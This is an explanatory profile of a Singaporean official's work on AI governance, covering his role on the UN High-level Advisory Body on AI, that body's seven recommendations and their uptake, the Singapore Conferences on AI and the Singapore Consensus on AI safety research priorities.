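The more ambitious services are mostly unfinished. In August 2025 the government was experimenting with AI agents that could guide people through applications for business licences and social aid, which can each involve several agencies. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) shows that it was still running trials that October. A public chatbot for official information was in beta testing in August 2026, and CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that it will not replace helplines or officers.

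That same month, a member of parliament asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI and how the government measured the gains. MDDI (2026) replied that almost 70% of public officers regularly used AI tools to analyse information, prepare drafts and process documents, but said the depth of use was "uneven across agencies". It declined to count systems because it said a simple count would not measure progress. That is reasonable, but the ministry also gave no figures for productivity or service quality.

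Part of the difficulty may be organisational. Phua argued in the interview that the people responsible for a problem and the people who build the software should work together from the start. Nearly two years later, in November 2026, Prime Minister Wong said at GovTech's anniversary dinner that policymakers and technologists needed to work together much earlier and more closely, according to CNA's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities, will continue to support retrenched officers* (2026).

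## The UN advisory body and his statements on AI rules

Dr He's most prominent role outside Singapore was his seat on the UN advisory body, which spent a year from October 2023 working out how countries might govern AI together. He also helped run one international conference in Singapore, contributed to another, and spoke at two events in 2024 with Chinese hosts or audiences.

### How the UN chose the members

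The UN opened nominations on 9 August 2023 and closed them on 31 August, according to an official email that Moreira (2023) forwarded in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*. People could nominate themselves. The terms in the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* called for leading expertise in AI governance or in a field that uses AI. Serving government officials were eligible, but all members would sit in their personal capacity.

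The UN received over 2,000 nominations, according to its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The advisory body's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, list more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The figures may differ because several people could nominate the same expert. About one nominee in fifty got a place.

Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 39 members on 26 October. They came from 33 countries and included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk; and a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

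It is not known who nominated Dr He or why the UN picked him, and neither he nor his ministry is known to have commented on the selection. According to InDiplomacy, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, welcomed the plan for an advisory body at the General Assembly on 22 September, but the UN did not name any members until a month later.

### Personal capacity and official titles

The UN listed Dr He under both of his government titles, although he did not represent the government on the body. The same was true of several other members, including a minister from the United Arab Emirates and the head of South Korea's data protection commission. Guterres said in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity* that members would serve in their personal capacity and that they brought deep experience from government, business and elsewhere.

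In principle, an official can draw on his experience to advise the UN without committing his government to anything. The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), states that it represents a "majority consensus", that no member had to endorse every point, and that its wording does not imply endorsement by any member's employer. The recommendations are therefore neither Singapore's official policy nor a reliable guide to Dr He's own opinions.

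In practice the separation is harder to maintain, because a serving civil servant is unlikely to argue publicly against his own government, whatever the terms of his appointment. Singapore also wanted influence in this area, since its national strategy aimed to make it a trusted international partner on AI.

Singapore's government hosted the advisory body's last in-person meeting on 28 and 29 May 2024. It also used the meeting to arrange a discussion between the members and officials from small states about the difficulties such countries face in AI governance, according to the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Empower enterprises to be smarter by adopting AI-enabled solutions* (2024). There is no record of what part Dr He played in hosting the meeting or arranging the discussion.

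### What the advisory body recommended

The UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023, less than two months after it first met. The members found a "global governance deficit" and proposed five principles for new institutions. Under these principles, AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop alongside data governance, involve many kinds of organisation, and rest on the UN Charter and international human rights law.

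The final report followed on 19 September 2024. Its strongest evidence for a deficit was a count of the countries that had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit. Seven rich countries, not including Singapore, were party to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none.

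The members made seven recommendations. Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and took up several of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the members proposed | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts would report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. | In operation, with 40 members |
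| Policy dialogue | Governments and other groups would meet twice a year to compare ways of governing AI. | Launched in 2025; met in Geneva in July 2026 |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps. | The compact asked standards bodies to cooperate; no exchange known |
| Capacity development network | Linked training centres would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs. | No network known |
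| Global fund | Public and private donors would help countries that cannot afford computing power, data and testing tools. | The compact asked for voluntary financing options; no fund known |
| Data framework | A UN agency would begin work on common rules for the origin, use and exchange of AI training data. | The compact encouraged cooperation on data sets; no framework known |
| AI office | A small office under the Secretary-General would support the other proposals and coordinate the UN's work on AI. | A digital technology office exists, with a wider remit than AI |

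The UN has carried out the first two proposals, and the last in a modified form. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026), and a comprehensive one is due in 2027. Leslie Teo, senior director of AI products at AI Singapore, is a member of the panel, according to his author page at The Business Times, *Leslie Teo*. Like the advisory body's members, the panel's experts serve in their personal capacity.

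The policy dialogue began with a launch meeting on 26 September 2025, which Singapore's minister welcomed in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (2025). The main meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026. Event officials described it as the first time all 193 member states had met to negotiate AI governance, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. The Geneva meeting came almost 22 months after the advisory body's final report, so the dialogue has started more slowly than the twice-yearly schedule the body's members wanted.

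The office in the table is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which held a session on science and AI governance in February 2026 (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). The compact included a request for an office that would build on the existing staff of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, which was cheaper and easier than starting again.

The proposals that have made the least progress are mostly those that would transfer money, computing power or data to poorer countries. The members had anticipated this difficulty, writing that it would be unrealistic to promise access to computing power when even the richest countries and companies struggled to get it. They asked only for a "floor under the AI divide". Even that requires donors, whereas a panel of unpaid experts costs little.

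### Criticism of the selection

One of the main criticisms came before the UN had chosen any members. In a letter to the UN's technology envoy, 28 civil society organisations objected that three weeks was too short to agree on joint candidates (Global Partners Digital, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Such groups usually appoint a committee, invite names and then deliberate, which gives less well-known people a chance. The signatories also complained that the UN would judge candidates on "suitability" without publishing what that meant.

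The organisations asked the UN to extend the deadline by six weeks, publish its criteria and the nominations, and guarantee seats for civil society. The UN kept the original deadline.

No reply to the letter is known, but the UN partly met the concern about civil society. The advisory body's members included Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights organisation in Pakistan, and Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian researcher who audits AI data sets. The body then consulted more than 2,000 people and reviewed over 250 written submissions, according to its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

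This is a reasonable answer to the charge of narrowness, but it does not explain how the members were chosen. Outsiders consulted afterwards can give their views but have no part in the decision. Dr He, for example, was well qualified, with experience in economics, software and government, but nobody outside the UN can tell how it weighed those qualities against his official position or his nationality.

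### His own contribution

There is no known record of anything Dr He said, wrote or proposed as a member of the advisory body. The final report does not credit its recommendations to individuals. The body's slides list four newspaper articles that members wrote around the time of the report's release, but none by Dr He. Artigas and Manyika wrote one together, and Nazneen Rajani, Anna Christmann and Haksoo Ko wrote one each.

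He may still have contributed a good deal. The members held more than a hundred virtual discussions and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore, mostly out of public view. SCAI's April 2025 profile still calls him a member, although the advisory body's 12-month mandate had ended the previous October.

### The first Singapore Conference on AI, December 2023

His role in the first SCAI is much better documented. SCAI's 2023 profile lists him as conference director. He shared the work with Wanyi Weng, who headed Singapore's National AI Office and Government Data Division, and with two people from the Topos Institute, a research organisation that builds tools for scientific collaboration. According to Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), the Singapore teams worked late nights and weekends to prepare the conference.

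The conference ran from 4 to 6 December, beginning on the day the government launched NAIS 2.0. Its 42 delegates came from universities, governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, which Dr He's thesis adviser, Abhijit Banerjee, had co-founded, was also represented.

The organisers dropped set speeches and made the whole event a discussion. They asked delegates to agree on important questions about AI before proposing answers, because experts in the field often arrive with fixed positions. Delegates started with 170 questions and used indicative votes to reduce them to 12. For each one, they wrote down their assumptions, worded the question precisely and described what progress would look like. They finished a 74-page report in three days.

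*Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), from the Ministry of Communications and Information, lists the 12 "SCAI Questions". They include how to make AI reliable, how countries can share data, how to decide whose values AI systems should follow, and how AI could improve education. Some are so broad that a definite answer is hard to imagine. For example, "What are optimal governance structures and regulatory measures for AI?" covers the whole field. The question about misinformation is more practical because it is about which "speed bumps" and incentives would suit the channels that spread it.

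According to Topos, four members of the UN advisory body attended SCAI and drew on the report at their own meeting in New York later that week. It is unclear whether Dr He was one of the four, or how much the questions influenced the UN body's interim report, which appeared the same month. Still, the timing gave Singapore an early chance to put its guests' ideas before the UN.

### Two appearances in 2024

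On 30 May 2024, the day after the UN meeting in Singapore ended, Dr He spoke at a dialogue held by Business China, an organisation that promotes ties between Singapore and China. The other speaker was Lei Ming, who runs the technology investment firm Bocean Capital and co-founded an AI centre at Peking University. They discussed AI's effect on governance from Singapore's perspective.

Business China's *Prominent Business Leaders Dialogue Series* records an audience of more than 80 and a lively question session, but summarises the discussion only as covering challenges, government efforts and "key considerations". The event produced no publicly known joint statement or policy paper. Ho (2024), *Prominent Business Leaders Dialogue Series Opening Remarks*, contains fuller comments on cybercrime, unemployment and American and Chinese policy, but these were made by the organisation's chief executive,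 who was introducing the speakers.

Five weeks later, on 5 July, Dr He spoke at a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a large annual event with a government meeting attached. The conference's main political outcome was the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, but nothing connects Dr He with it. Zhu (2024), in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, reports that the declaration represented China's position and came out on the opening day, 4 July.

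In his clearest known statement on AI rules, he said in his speech that "policymakers need to humbly adopt a continual learning mindset" and should "learn from experts from academia and industry". Caixin reported that he argued more broadly that officials should consult people from all walks of life before making rules, because misuse of AI could do harm. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's site also lists bias, privacy, job losses and environmental damage as concerns, but no transcript is known, and such a summary is poor evidence of what he said or how much weight he gave each concern.

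### What his advice means for the timing of rules

The most obvious reading of the Shanghai speech is that governments should not rush to regulate, since wide consultation takes time. But his point about continual learning can also support acting early, because officials who expect to keep learning can issue provisional guidance and revise it.

Singapore's practice is close to this second reading. It published a voluntary governance framework for AI in 2019, well before ChatGPT, and had extended it to generative AI by the time he spoke. In January 2025 Gan Kim Yong, a deputy prime minister, described the country's approach as a "very light touch in terms of regulation" combined with detailed guidance, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*. Gan's description is consistent with Dr He's advice.

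The approach works well when mistakes are easy to correct. If a guideline on chatbots turns out to be too loose, the government can tighten it the following year. It works less well for severe or permanent harms. In 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Dr He does not address this problem in his published remarks. He has not said how officials should judge when they have learned enough to make a binding rule, or what to do if the experts they consult disagree.

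His advice to learn from industry also brings up the worry about regulatory capture that junior policymakers raised with Andrea Phua. Consulting people from all walks of life would help balance companies' influence if the other groups have enough time and technical support to take part properly. The civil society groups that wrote to the UN in 2023 thought they had not had enough time.

### The Singapore Consensus

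SCAI returned on 26 April 2025 as a meeting on the science of AI safety, with Dr He as a contributor this time rather than the conference director. The meeting coincided with a large research conference that brought some 8,500 participants to Singapore, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025). Many of the relevant scientists were therefore already in the city.

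More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, and the result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The organisers began with the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, and with research agendas from companies, governments and universities. They revised the text over several rounds of comments to find points most participants agreed on.

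The document divides safety research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Rival countries and companies can agree on research more easily than on law, because they can all benefit from better ways to test a system even if they disagree about who should be allowed to build it. The consensus gives researchers and funders a shared list of problems but does not oblige any government or company to work on them.

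Singapore continued the series by hosting a second scientific exchange in May 2026, again with more than 100 contributors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed in August. The contributors included Leslie Teo and staff from Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the Shanghai AI Lab.

### Extreme risks

Dr He has made no known public statement about extreme risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it. Caixin reported that in Shanghai he discussed the danger of people misusing AI.

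The groups he worked with did discuss such risks. Delegates at the 2023 Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) devoted one of their 12 questions to catastrophic risks and ongoing harms, and acknowledged that people disagree about how likely, severe and urgent these are. *The SCAI Questions* (2023) carries a notice that the questions do not necessarily represent the views of participants or organisers, so they cannot be assumed to reflect his views, although he was conference director.

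Members of the UN advisory body had heard from people who feared extinction and from others who expected enormous benefits, and wrote that they did not know which future was more likely. They concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities, but also discussed an international AI agency and accepted that, if the dangers became more acute, the world might need institutions with powers to monitor, verify and enforce rules. It is not known what position, if any, Dr He took on that passage.

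His silence is weak evidence of what he thinks, because in Singapore ministers, rather than civil servants like him, usually take public positions on contested questions.
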